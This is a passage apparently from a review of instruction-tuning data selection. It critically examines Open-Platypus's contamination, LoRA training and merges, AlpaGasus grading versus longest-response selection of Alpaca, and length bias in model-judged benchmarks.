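These steps select for subject and variety, but they don't test whether answers are correct. That matters most for PRM800K. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 75,000 machine-written solutions to 12,000 problems and had people label each step as positive, negative or neutral. They deliberately favoured solutions that looked convincing but reached a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues do not explain how they chose among these solutions, and keeping the longer answer would not remove the wrong ones.

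Open-Platypus is also much larger than LIMA's dataset, although it is called small. *Reformatted Alignment* (2024) reports that Open-Platypus responses average about 225 tokens, which makes roughly 5.6 million response tokens in total, about eight times as many as in LIMA's 1,000 examples.

### Three classes of match with test questions

Lee and colleagues then looked for test questions in their training data. They examined every training question that scored above 80 percent similarity with a test question and sorted the matches into three classes. The paper illustrates each with a pair:

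| Class | Training question and answer | Test question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Number of edges in a complete graph with 10 vertices: 45 | The same question, after a sentence defining a complete graph: 45 |
| Gray area | Largest organ of the human body: epidermis | Largest organ of the human body: skin |
| Similar but different | Volume formed by rotating the region between $y=x$ and $y=x^2$ about the $x$-axis: $2\pi/15$ | Volume formed by rotating the same region about the $y$-axis: $\pi/6$ |

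A duplicate is a near-exact copy, with at most an extra word or a small rearrangement. Gray-area questions are general-knowledge questions that are not exact copies but have synonymous answers, or whose precise answer appears in the training response. In a "similar but different" pair, a small change in the question changes the answer. The two volume problems share most of their wording, so an embedding model places them close together, but someone who had memorised the first answer would get the second wrong.

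The borders between the three classes are a matter of judgement. The test question about graphs has an extra sentence, which is more than a minor rearrangement, and the epidermis is strictly only the outer layer of the skin. But the researchers removed all three classes from the training set, so doubtful classifications affected only the published number of leaks, which counts just the duplicates, and not the training data.

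By that count they found 77 leaked questions each in MATH and PRM800K, 13 each in airoboros and OpenAssistant-Guanaco, and none in the other seven sources. The 77 are probably the same problems in both sets, because PRM800K takes its problems from MATH. The researchers also searched datasets that other developers had used, to decide which models were safe to merge with. They found 71 leaks in SciQ, a set of science questions, and none in the first 25,000 rows of Dolphin. On their project page, Lee and colleagues list a further 6 in OpenBookQA. They concede that some test questions may have slipped through, and a reworded question can easily fall below a similarity cut-off.

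### Training with LoRA

To save computation, Lee and colleagues left the original weights of Llama 2 unchanged and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix $W$, the method learns two much thinner matrices, $A$ and $B$, and uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

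If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so it can be added to $W$. The rank $r$ sets the size of the adapter, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly it acts. Lee and colleagues chose 16 for both, which makes the factor in front of $BA$ equal to 1. They hoped this would keep the adapter from overpowering the base model.

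Each layer of Llama 2 has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own. The researchers first put adapters on the attention matrices. They later switched to the three feed-forward matrices, because earlier research had found that adapters worked better there unless they were extremely small.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, each feed-forward matrix measures 5,120 by 13,824 and so holds about 70.8 million numbers. The adapter for one matrix needs only

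$$16 \times (5{,}120 + 13{,}824) = 303{,}104$$

numbers. With three such matrices in each of 40 layers, the total is

$$303{,}104 \times 3 \times 40 = 36{,}372{,}480.$$

That is about 0.28 percent of the model's parameters, close to the 0.27 percent Lee and colleagues report. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 142 million trainable parameters, or 0.2 percent.

Training took one pass over the data in batches of 16, or roughly 1,560 updates, with the usual loss. The smaller model took 5 hours on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. According to the paper, the larger took 22 hours on four, or 88 processor-hours. However, the group's Hugging Face page for the model, garage-bAInd's *Platypus2-70B*, lists eight processors. If training still took 22 hours, the total would be 176 processor-hours.

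For comparison, Lee and colleagues cite the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, which took 3 hours to train on eight A100s, or 24 processor-hours. Platypus's 13-billion-parameter model needed about a fifth as much processor time despite being nearly twice as large. Curation explains only part of the difference, because Alpaca's developers trained every weight and used twice as many examples.

### Merging

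An adapter can be added permanently to the weights it was trained with, simply by calculating $W'$ once and storing it. It can also be added to a different model, provided that model started from the same base. Suppose another developer has fine-tuned Llama 2 and changed a matrix from $W$ to $W + D$. Adding the Platypus adapter gives

$$W + D + BA.$$

If one weight was 0.50 in Llama 2, the other developer raised it to 0.56, and the adapter subtracts 0.02, the merged weight is 0.54. Merging requires no further training. The merged model is meant to keep what each round of tuning added, but it may not, because the adapter was trained without $D$.

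Lee and colleagues merged Platypus with general-purpose assistants and with more specialised models. For the merge with Dolphin, they used the complete Platypus model rather than the adapter alone. They avoided models whose training data they knew to contain test questions. Where developers had not published their data, Lee and colleagues assumed it contained none.

The merges changed the partner models' average scores modestly. The 13-billion-parameter version of Stable Beluga gained 1.05 points, and the two sizes of a model called Camel gained 0.43 and 0.63. The merge with Dolphin scored 0.07 points below Dolphin. The merge that topped the ranking gained 0.18 points over its partner.

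### First place by nine questions

In August 2023 the leaderboard ranked models by their average score on four tests: ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions; HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage; MMLU; and TruthfulQA. The table gives selected rows for 10 August, with Lee and colleagues' ranks for the 70-billion-parameter models. They tested Camel-Platypus2-70B themselves because its official result was still pending. The scores in the last row, for the base model, come from *SOLAR 10.7B* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), and their average is calculated here.

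| Rank | Model | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Platypus2-70B-instruct | 71.84 | 87.94 | 70.48 | 62.26 | 73.13 |
| 2 | Upstage's Llama-2-70b-instruct-v2 | 71.08 | 87.89 | 70.58 | 62.25 | 72.95 |
| 5 | Camel-Platypus2-70B | 71.16 | 87.66 | 69.80 | 57.77 | 71.60 |
| 9 | airoboros-l2-70b | 70.39 | 87.82 | 70.31 | 55.20 | 70.93 |
| 11 | Dolphin-Platypus2-70B | 70.39 | 86.70 | 69.04 | 56.65 | 70.69 |
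| 12 | llama-2-70b-Guanaco | 68.26 | 88.32 | 70.23 | 55.69 | 70.63 |
| 15 | Platypus2-70B | 70.65 | 87.15 | 70.08 | 52.37 | 70.06 |
| – | Llama 2 70B, base model | 67.32 | 87.33 | 69.83 | 44.92 | 67.35 |

The winner's lead over the second-placed model comes from four small differences:

$$\frac{0.76 + 0.05 - 0.10 + 0.01}{4} = 0.18.$$

Nearly all of the lead comes from ARC-Challenge, where the gap is 0.76 points. That test has 1,172 questions, so the gap is about nine correct answers. Whether this is more than luck depends on how many questions only one of the two models got right. If there were 61 such questions, and the leading model got 35 of them and the other model 26, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten.

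The winner, garage-bAInd's *Platypus2-70B-instruct*, is a merge of Platypus2-70B with a model from Upstage, a South Korean company, according to its Hugging Face page. Upstage's model was the one in second place. Lee and colleagues reported that the winner scored higher than its merge partner by 0.77 points on ARC-Challenge, 0.05 on HellaSwag and 0.01 on TruthfulQA, and their changes for the 57 subjects of MMLU average −0.10. Apart from rounding, these figures match the gaps between first and second place.

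Upstage's model already scored 5.60 points above the base model, and merging it with Platypus added 0.18. Platypus alone scored 2.71 points above the base, so most of that gain disappeared in the merge. The first-place ranking is therefore evidence that merging can slightly improve a strong model, but much weaker evidence of what fine-tuning on 25,000 questions can do.

Lee and colleagues also list OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was not officially ranked, with an average of 71.9. Their top-ranked model had a higher average only because of TruthfulQA, where it scored 62.26 to GPT-3.5's 47. On ARC-Challenge, GPT-3.5 scored 85.2 and their model scored 71.84.

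Among 13-billion-parameter models, a Platypus merge again came first, this time with Stable Beluga. It averaged 63.96, just ahead of an unrelated model at 63.83. Platypus2-13B on its own averaged 61.35 and came twentieth.

### What 25,000 questions changed

The cleanest evidence about the dataset comes from comparing Platypus2-70B with its base model. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gives the same four scores for the base model as Kim and colleagues do, so those scores are not in doubt.

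| Test | Base model | Platypus2-70B | Change | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67.32 | 70.65 | +3.33 | 31% |
| HellaSwag | 87.33 | 87.15 | −0.18 | −2% |
| MMLU | 69.83 | 70.08 | +0.25 | 2% |
| TruthfulQA | 44.92 | 52.37 | +7.45 | 69% |

More than two-thirds of the improvement came from TruthfulQA, whose questions about common falsehoods have little to do with competition mathematics. The MMLU score barely changed, though the benchmark covers many science and mathematics subjects. The gain on ARC-Challenge is closer to what a science dataset would be expected to produce, but other data can produce it too.

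Kim and colleagues trained their own 10.7-billion-parameter base model on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 general instructions with no special focus on science. The model gained 5.71 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.43 on HellaSwag, 0.40 on MMLU and 15.08 on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA again accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain and MMLU for almost none. The base model and training settings differed from those used for Platypus, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. But the similar pattern suggests that Platypus's scores rose largely because of instruction tuning in general rather than the subjects its developers chose.

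The leaderboard later added other tests, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Platypus2-70B scored 33.06 on it, 21 points below the base model's 54.06, even though it had been trained largely on mathematics. The scoring program was faulty, however, and ignored everything in a response after the first colon. *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* includes a correct solution that the program cut off just before the final sum and marked wrong. A Hugging Face employee confirmed the problem.

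In *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, another user, ArkaAbacus, traced the fault to one version of the testing software, the same version named on the Platypus pages. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to put colons in its working, in which case the score reflects punctuation. It may also have made the model worse at arithmetic, and we can't distinguish these effects from the published score alone.

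### Results by subject

Lee and colleagues also broke down the MMLU results by subject, across all 57 subjects. They compared each merged model with the model Platypus was merged with, not with Llama 2, so the figures measure what Platypus added to a model that others had already tuned. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Subject | Questions | Camel 13B | Stable Beluga 13B | Upstage 70B | Dolphin 70B | Camel 70B |
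|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 126 | −0.79 | +9.52 | +6.35 | +5.56 | +10.32 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | +3.46 | +4.17 | +3.65 | +2.87 | +2.87 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | +1.56 | +8.60 | +4.80 | +9.50 | +3.58 |
| Machine learning | 112 | −5.36 | −6.25 | +11.61 | +8.04 | +13.39 |
| High-school mathematics | 270 | −2.59 | +4.44 | −1.85 | −3.70 | −7.41 |
| College physics | 102 | +0.98 | −0.98 | −8.82 | −4.90 | −6.86 |
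| Electrical engineering | 145 | −8.28 | −4.83 | −4.83 | −6.21 | −6.21 |

The paper's discussion gives relative changes, which look larger than the same changes in percentage points. A rise of 26.32 percent in machine learning is 13.39 percentage points, or 15 questions out of 112. A fall of 20.93 percent in college physics is 8.82 points, or 9 questions out of 102. With 57 subjects and five merges, there are 285 changes, and some would be this large by chance.

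The results for professional law are harder to dismiss, because the subject has 1,534 questions and every merge answered at least 44 more of them correctly. ReClor, one of the 11 sources, consists of passages with questions about the logic of an argument, which may have helped with both law and formal logic. Although the dataset was meant to improve performance in science, all five merges did worse in electrical engineering, all three larger ones did worse in college physics, and four of the five did worse in high-school mathematics.

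Lee and colleagues suggest that merging broadens a model's knowledge, citing a consistent rise in TruthfulQA scores across the merges, but their own figures do not show a consistent rise. Both smaller models gained more than 2 points, while the three larger ones changed by +0.01, −0.78 and +0.31.

### Comparisons the paper lacks

Lee and colleagues call their result a testament to the quality of Open-Platypus, but they did not test that explanation. They did not train a model on a random or unfiltered sample of the 11 sources for comparison. They also did not compare training on science questions with training on an equal number of general ones. Without these comparisons, nobody can say how much of the gain came from curation, how much from the choice of subjects, and how much would have followed from any reasonable instruction tuning.

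The ranking allows a rough comparison between the curated mixture and two of its sources before filtering. Two of the models above Platypus2-70B share their names with airoboros and Guanaco, the two broad datasets that Lee and colleagues had filtered by keyword. If those models used the sets as published, their developers trained the same base model without the filtering or the added mathematics. They averaged 70.93 and 70.63, compared with 70.06 for Platypus2-70B, and also scored slightly higher on MMLU. The comparison is loose because the training settings were different. Each of the two sets also contained 13 leaked test questions, which could affect a score on one of the smaller tests by more than a point. Still, the results give no sign that the curated mixture was better than the two unfiltered datasets.

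The Platypus merges also lacked a control. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of two of their own models, whose training data largely overlapped. The two models had mean scores of 70.03 and 70.88 on six tests, and the merged model scored 71.11, 0.23 points above the better one. A gain as large as the Platypus merge's 0.18 can therefore come from combining two similar models, without a specially curated dataset. Lee and colleagues also tried merging with several different models and recommend repeated testing to find good partners. Picking the best of several merges by their scores on the ranking's own tests tends to favour one that scored well by chance.

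### Open-Platypus in later experiments

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each of four datasets, including the Platypus dataset. They then repeated the training with small random numbers added to the vectors that represent the tokens. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's responses to 805 prompts with those of DaVinci003.

| Training set | Examples | Win rate | Win rate with noise |
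|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 29.79% | 64.69% |
| Open-Platypus | 25,000 | 62.00% | 70.61% |
| ShareGPT | 70,000 | 68.74% | 76.28% |
| Evol-Instruct | 70,000 | 70.34% | 79.60% |

Open-Platypus did far better than Alpaca with half as many examples, although its developers had not designed it for conversation. It did worse than both larger sets, one made up of users' conversations with ChatGPT and the other of instructions that ChatGPT had made more complex. The result seems to support the claim that better data can make up for having less of it, but only up to a point.

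But adding noise reduced the gap between Alpaca and Open-Platypus from 32 points to 6 (last column), with no change to the examples. Jain and colleagues think that noise keeps a model from copying the training responses too closely, including their length. Alpaca's responses average about 66 tokens, less than a third as many as those in Open-Platypus, and AlpacaEval, the test used here, tends to reward longer answers. Jain and colleagues argue that length alone can't explain the improvement. Still, because noise removed most of the gap, much of Alpaca's disadvantage probably came from how its responses were written rather than what they taught.

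*Reformatted Alignment* tested whether better presentation could improve Open-Platypus further. ChatGPT rewrote responses to fit formats that people had designed for 46 kinds of task, and it used web search results for some factual questions. The format for a mathematics puzzle had a short analysis, numbered steps, an explanation and a conclusion. The rewriting substantially changed 28.5 percent of the responses in Open-Platypus and made them slightly shorter on average.

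The gains were small and mixed. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-3.5, rose from 55.71 to 58.20 percent. The average on MT-Bench fell from 5.94 to 5.88 because follow-up answers worsened more than first answers improved. With Mistral-7B, both scores rose, but the score on a third test of conversation fell slightly. Llama 2's average accuracy on two sets of reasoning and exam questions rose from 39.65 to 41.35 percent. The researchers suggest that clearer formats or the retrieved facts may have helped.

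Before any rewriting, the same experiments compared Open-Platypus with No Robots, a set of 10,000 examples written by skilled annotators. The Llama model won 55.71 percent of comparisons after training on Open-Platypus and 44.25 percent after training on No Robots. Responses in the two sets are about equally long, so length can't explain this difference. The number of examples might, since Open-Platypus has two and a half times as many.

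### The MATH test problems in the training data

Lee and colleagues disclose in their limitations section that they trained on both the training and test sets of PRM800K, except for questions too similar to their benchmarks. PRM800K splits the MATH problems differently from MATH itself, which has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. Lightman and colleagues had moved 4,500 of those test problems into PRM800K's training set and kept the other 500 for evaluation. Because Lee and colleagues used both sets, they could have trained on any of MATH's 5,000 test problems.

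Their search for leaks would not have removed these problems, because it compared the training data with the tests used in the paper, and MATH was not one of them. A MATH test problem stayed in unless it resembled a question from one of those tests or another question already in the set. Lee and colleagues don't report how many remained.

The overlap doesn't affect the August 2023 ranking, which did not include MATH. But a Platypus model's MATH score can't measure how well it solves unfamiliar problems. The same applies to its score on MATH-500, a test researchers now often use, which consists of the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back. The problem also extends to other models, because other developers have reused the dataset. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026), for example, describes a competition entry whose training data came mainly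 from Open-Platypus.

Such scores may reflect memorisation of leaked test problems. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models pretrained on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models that had seen copies lost their advantage when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so they had memorised solutions without becoming better at mathematics. Platypus trained on its examples only once, during fine-tuning, so the inflation may be much smaller. Measuring it would require removing the MATH test problems from Open-Platypus, training the model again and comparing the two scores.

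## Alpaca cut down: filtering by score, by length, and what judges reward

Neither LIMA nor Platypus compared its finished dataset with a random draw from the same pool. Other researchers ran that comparison on Alpaca by training models on different parts of it. One teacher model wrote all of Alpaca, so differences between the resulting models are better evidence about the effect of selection. However, most of the scores come from model judges, which tend to reward long, tidy answers even when the answers are wrong.

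### 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) set out to build an instruction-tuned model on an academic budget. They prompted OpenAI's DaVinci003 with samples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and responses, and had it write more. This produced 52,002 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on them cost less than $100.

Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's responses with DaVinci003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The prompts were everyday requests, such as writing emails and social media posts, which seldom have a single right answer. Alpaca seemed to make up facts even more often than DaVinci003 did. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

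In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) list many faults in Alpaca's training data: invented facts, wrong answers, empty responses, instructions that run together, nonsensical requests and requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as drawing a picture. One example asks for a company logo, and the response is a placeholder meaning "no output". Another asks whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable, and the response begins "Animal: No".

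### Grading every example

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT to find the bad examples automatically. They gave it each instruction with its response and asked it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5 and explain the rating. If $V$ is the whole pool and $G(x)$ is the grade of example $x$, the selected set is

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge 4.5\}.$$

The filter kept 9,229 examples, or 17.75 percent of the pool. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA on them with Alpaca's training script and called the result AlpaGasus.

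ChatGPT's grades are rough. It gave 2.5 out of 5 to a response that said only "No output required" to a request for a poster, and explained that the score was halfway between completely inaccurate and completely accurate. A list of soft drinks that included milkshakes twice received 4.5 and stayed in the dataset. A correct comparison of commercial and investment banks received 4.0 and was removed, partly because ChatGPT faulted it for too little detail, although the researchers had asked only about accuracy.

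The comparison used 730 prompts from four existing test sets. GPT-4 scored each pair of responses out of ten, then scored them again with the order reversed. AlpaGasus did better than the model trained on all of Alpaca on every test set, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples. Extra training can't explain the win over full Alpaca, because the 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus received about 216 updates and the full-Alpaca model about 1,219, both over three epochs with batches of 128.

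Human raters, like GPT-4, preferred AlpaGasus to full Alpaca more often than the reverse. Three raters judged 160 pairs of responses from the larger models, and the majority preferred AlpaGasus in 63, Alpaca in 33 and neither in 64. Two equally good models would produce a gap that wide only about three times in a thousand. The raters did not compare AlpaGasus with the model trained on random examples, so the only evidence on whether the grades were useful comes from GPT-4's preferences and the test scores below.

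| Test | 7B, full set | 7B, graded 9,000 | 7B, random 9,000 | 13B, full set | 13B, graded 9,000 | 13B, random 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 33.01 | 33.76 | 31.89 | 38.67 | 38.92 | 38.60 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 25.87 | 26.03 | 25.88 | 33.84 | 34.40 | 33.40 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.69 | 12.20 | 11.59 | 15.74 | 15.86 | 15.24 |
| MMLU | 40.86 | 38.78 | 36.93 | 47.89 | 46.12 | 44.98 |

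The graded set beat the random one in all eight comparisons, though often by very little. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the difference was one problem for each model size. The largest differences between the graded and full sets were on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, where the full set did better by about 290 questions for the smaller model and 250 for the larger.

More data also helped within the filtered set. Models trained on a random third or two-thirds of the 9,229 examples did worse than AlpaGasus, which used all of them, and matching full Alpaca took about 6,000 examples. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 let in 39,000 examples and produced a model no better than full Alpaca on two of the four test sets. These results support removing bad examples, but they don't suggest that a smaller dataset is better in itself.

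Filtering also changed the mix of subjects. It removed 88 percent of the examples that mentioned common programming languages, leaving 85 of 718, compared with 82 percent of the whole pool. Chen and colleagues say this is why AlpaGasus did not improve at coding in GPT-4's comparisons.

They also present the method as a way to save money, since training the smaller model took 14 minutes instead of 80. But Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, put the cost of grading Alpaca at $12.66 and the cost of training on all of it at $15.60. If training cost is proportional to the number of examples, training on only the examples kept after grading costs about $2.77, which brings the total with grading to $15.43. That saves 17 cents, although anyone who trains several models needs to grade the data only once.

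### The 1,000 longest responses

Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler rule that requires no grading. They kept the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. For comparison, they also trained models on LIMA, on the full Alpaca dataset, and on the 1,000 examples with the highest AlpaGasus grades. They trained for 15 epochs on each small set and for three on the full dataset, or five with the largest base model.

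GPT-4 judged the models' responses to 1,030 prompts. With Llama-2-7B as the base model, it rated the model trained on the longest responses better than the one trained on LIMA in 46.3 percent of cases and worse in 28.3 percent. The model trained on the longest responses also beat those trained on the top-graded examples and on the full pool, and Google's PaLM-2, as a second judge, agreed. With Llama-2-13B, however, the model trained on LIMA won.

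The group also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares its own responses to 805 prompts with each model's. The table shows each model's win rate as a percentage, followed by its average response length in characters in brackets.

| Training set | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all 52,000 | 2.74 (586) | 3.42 (450) | 3.90 (556) |
| Alpaca, 1,000 top-graded | 2.69 (745) | 4.91 (502) | 4.87 (540) |
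| LIMA | 2.74 (1,360) | 6.76 (1,197) | 5.64 (1,097) |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest | 3.16 (1,810) | 7.13 (937) | 4.80 (1,104) |
| Alpaca, 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00 (1,732) | 11.74 (1,170) | 8.44 (1,646) |

Llama-2-7B trained on the longest responses beats the same model trained on LIMA by 0.42 points, or between three and four of the 805 prompts. Rewriting the responses made far more difference than selecting them. For the last row, GPT-3.5 criticised each of the 1,000 longest responses and wrote a better-structured version. Training on these versions nearly doubled Llama-2-7B's win rate while making the model's own responses slightly shorter, so the judge rewards other features of style besides length.

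On MT-Bench, the test with follow-up questions, the choice of training data hardly mattered for Llama-2-7B. The model scored 3.96 with the longest examples and 3.95 with LIMA. It scored 3.74 with all 52,000 examples, 3.74 with 1,000 random ones, and 3.63 with the 1,000 top-graded ones. A small set was therefore enough on this test, but selecting examples by grade gave no advantage over selecting them at random.

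Selecting by length helped much more on Alpaca than on Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that ChatGPT had made more complex. With PaLM-2 as the judge, a model trained on the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples beat one trained on a random 1,000 in 72.1 percent of cases and lost in 9.9 percent. On Evol-Instruct, the figures were 39.7 and 31.2 percent. Evol-Instruct's examples are generally better than Alpaca's, which leaves less room for selection to help.

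### Length bias and how to correct for it

If judges prefer longer responses, a model trained on long ones may win without being more useful. To try to rule this out, Zhao and colleagues prevented the models trained on full Alpaca and on its top-graded examples from ending a response before 150 tokens. The model trained on the longest examples still won, but forcing the other models to continue after they had finished likely padded their responses and put them at a disadvantage. In a fairer test, the researchers used prompts to bring the Mistral models' responses to similar lengths. The model trained on the longest examples averaged 184 tokens per response and still beat the one trained on full Alpaca, which averaged 197.

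They also doubled the maximum response length, which made responses longer on average but left the win rate almost unchanged. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a higher limit affects only responses that had reached the old one, and those are likely to be repetitive.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the bias by varying only how much detail they asked the same model to give. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a win rate of 50 percent against itself by definition. Its win rate fell to 22.9 percent when they asked it to be concise and rose to 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible.

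Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability that the tested model's response is better, and the ordinary win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois and colleagues fit them with the formula

$$p = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

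Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two responses. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of the length differences, puts all models on a common scale. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model, and $\psi\gamma_x$ accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each further increase in length matters less. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the probabilities the formula gives when the length term is set to zero.

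Take a prompt for which the difficulty term is zero, and suppose the fitted values are $\theta = -0.5$ and $\phi = 1$. If the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, then $\tanh(1) \approx 0.762$ and

$$p = \sigma(-0.5 + 0.762) = \sigma(0.262) \approx 0.565.$$

The model looks slightly better than the baseline. Without the length term,

$$p = \sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.378,$$

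and it looks clearly worse. Making the response three standard deviations longer would raise the uncorrected probability only to 0.621.

After correction, the GPT-4 Turbo model's win rate ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, so length still had an influence, but a much smaller one. The original Alpaca 7B, whose answers are very short, rose from 2.6 to 5.9 percent. In the uncorrected results for Llama-2-7B, training on the longest examples beat training on full Alpaca by 0.42 points, and Alpaca 7B's rise of 3.3 points is nearly eight times that lead. Because the base models differ, these figures can't settle which training set would win after correction, but such a small uncorrected lead is little evidence that the longest examples produce a better model.

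The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. These ranged from weak open models to the best commercial assistants of the time. A judge can rank such a varied group almost correctly and still be unable to separate two models that share a base and differ only in 1,000 training examples.

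Developers can still exploit the corrected score. If they cut a model's bad responses to a few characters, the regression may attribute the losses to length and remove them. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, the score rose from 3.7 to 25.9 percent, and a safeguard in the fitting procedure lowered it only to 12.2 percent. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23 and 29 percent when only the requested length changed. Responses without content have also scored highly on benchmarks of this kind.

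### Whether the AlpaGasus filter finds quality or length

The AlpaGasus filter doesn't simply select long responses. Zhao and colleagues found that most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest examples had a grade of 3.5, well below the threshold, and that very few were among the 1,000 top-graded ones. Two-word answers could get full marks, such as "Good luck" as a translation of "Bonne chance". Compared with models trained on all of Alpaca, models trained on the top-graded examples wrote responses that were 27 percent longer with Llama-2-7B and 12 percent longer with Mistral, but slightly shorter with Llama-2-13B. Length may therefore explain some, but not all, of the filter's success with judges.

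Showing that the filter finds quality is harder. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) applied both methods to Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees. GPT-4 judged the resulting Llama-2-7B models. The scores below are the share of prompts won minus the share lost, plus 1, so anything above 1 is a net win.

| Pool | Examples kept | Graded, against full pool | Graded, against random | Longest, against full pool | Longest, against random |
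|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Alpaca | 9,000 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| Evol-Instruct | 4,200 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| Dolly | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| Dolly | 3,000 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

Selecting examples by grade helped on Alpaca, but on Dolly the top 1,000 did slightly worse than a random 1,000. Models trained on the longest examples won every comparison in the table. On Evol-Instruct, though, Shen first tried the longest 1,000, which did worse than the full pool, and then raised the number to 4,200. Shen also examined 50 cases in which the model trained on Alpaca's longest 1,000 examples beat the model trained on all of Alpaca. In 33 of them, Shen found that both responses met the request about equally well and GPT-4 chose the more detailed one. Shen agreed that the detail made those responses more helpful.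 GPT-4 chose a worse response because of its detail in only 4 cases.

Shen also measured average accuracy on seven tests, using models trained on Alpaca with identical settings.

| Training set | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 47.37 |
| All 52,000 examples | 46.19 |
| 1,000 random | 47.90 |
| 1,000 top-graded | 48.11 |
| 1,000 longest | 49.90 |

Training on 1,000 random examples beat training on the full set by 1.71 points, and selecting examples by grade added only another 0.21. Most of the top-graded set's advantage over the full set therefore came from training on less data. Training on the full set even lowered the base model's accuracy, perhaps because it involved far more updates on flawed examples.

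Training on the longest responses beat training on random ones by 2 points, and a judge's taste can't explain the difference. Nearly half of this lead came from BBH, where the random set scored 35.19 and the longest 41.30. The base model had scored 39.63, so the long examples mainly avoided a loss on that test. They may train a model more effectively because each contains more tokens.

Diddee and Ippolito repeated the comparison with length-controlled win rates. They trained LLaMA 7B on subsets of four pools, including Alpaca and Dolly, and drew three random subsets as baselines. Neither selection by grade nor selection by length beat the random subsets consistently across pools and sizes. They used only 300 of AlpacaEval's prompts, so chance alone could move a win rate by about 3 points, and they may have missed small advantages. Still, a selection method that beats random selection only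 on some pools is not a general measure of quality. Relative response length also predicted held-out loss better than a judge's grades in Necula and colleagues' 2026 comparison, though perhaps for partly mechanical reasons.

### Imitating ChatGPT

Long before these comparisons, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had found that style could mislead people as well as model judges. Their May 2023 paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested the belief that anyone could match ChatGPT by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. Alpaca's near-tie with DaVinci003 had encouraged that belief.

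They collected conversations that users had shared online, an existing set of ChatGPT's answers to questions, and exchanges from public chat servers. From these they made training sets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They also varied the base model, using GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They trained each model for one epoch.

About 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The researchers removed programming prompts from this comparison because the workers couldn't reliably check the answers. The workers rated roughly 70 percent of the best model's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Ratings soon stopped improving with more imitation data but kept rising with a larger base model. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern.

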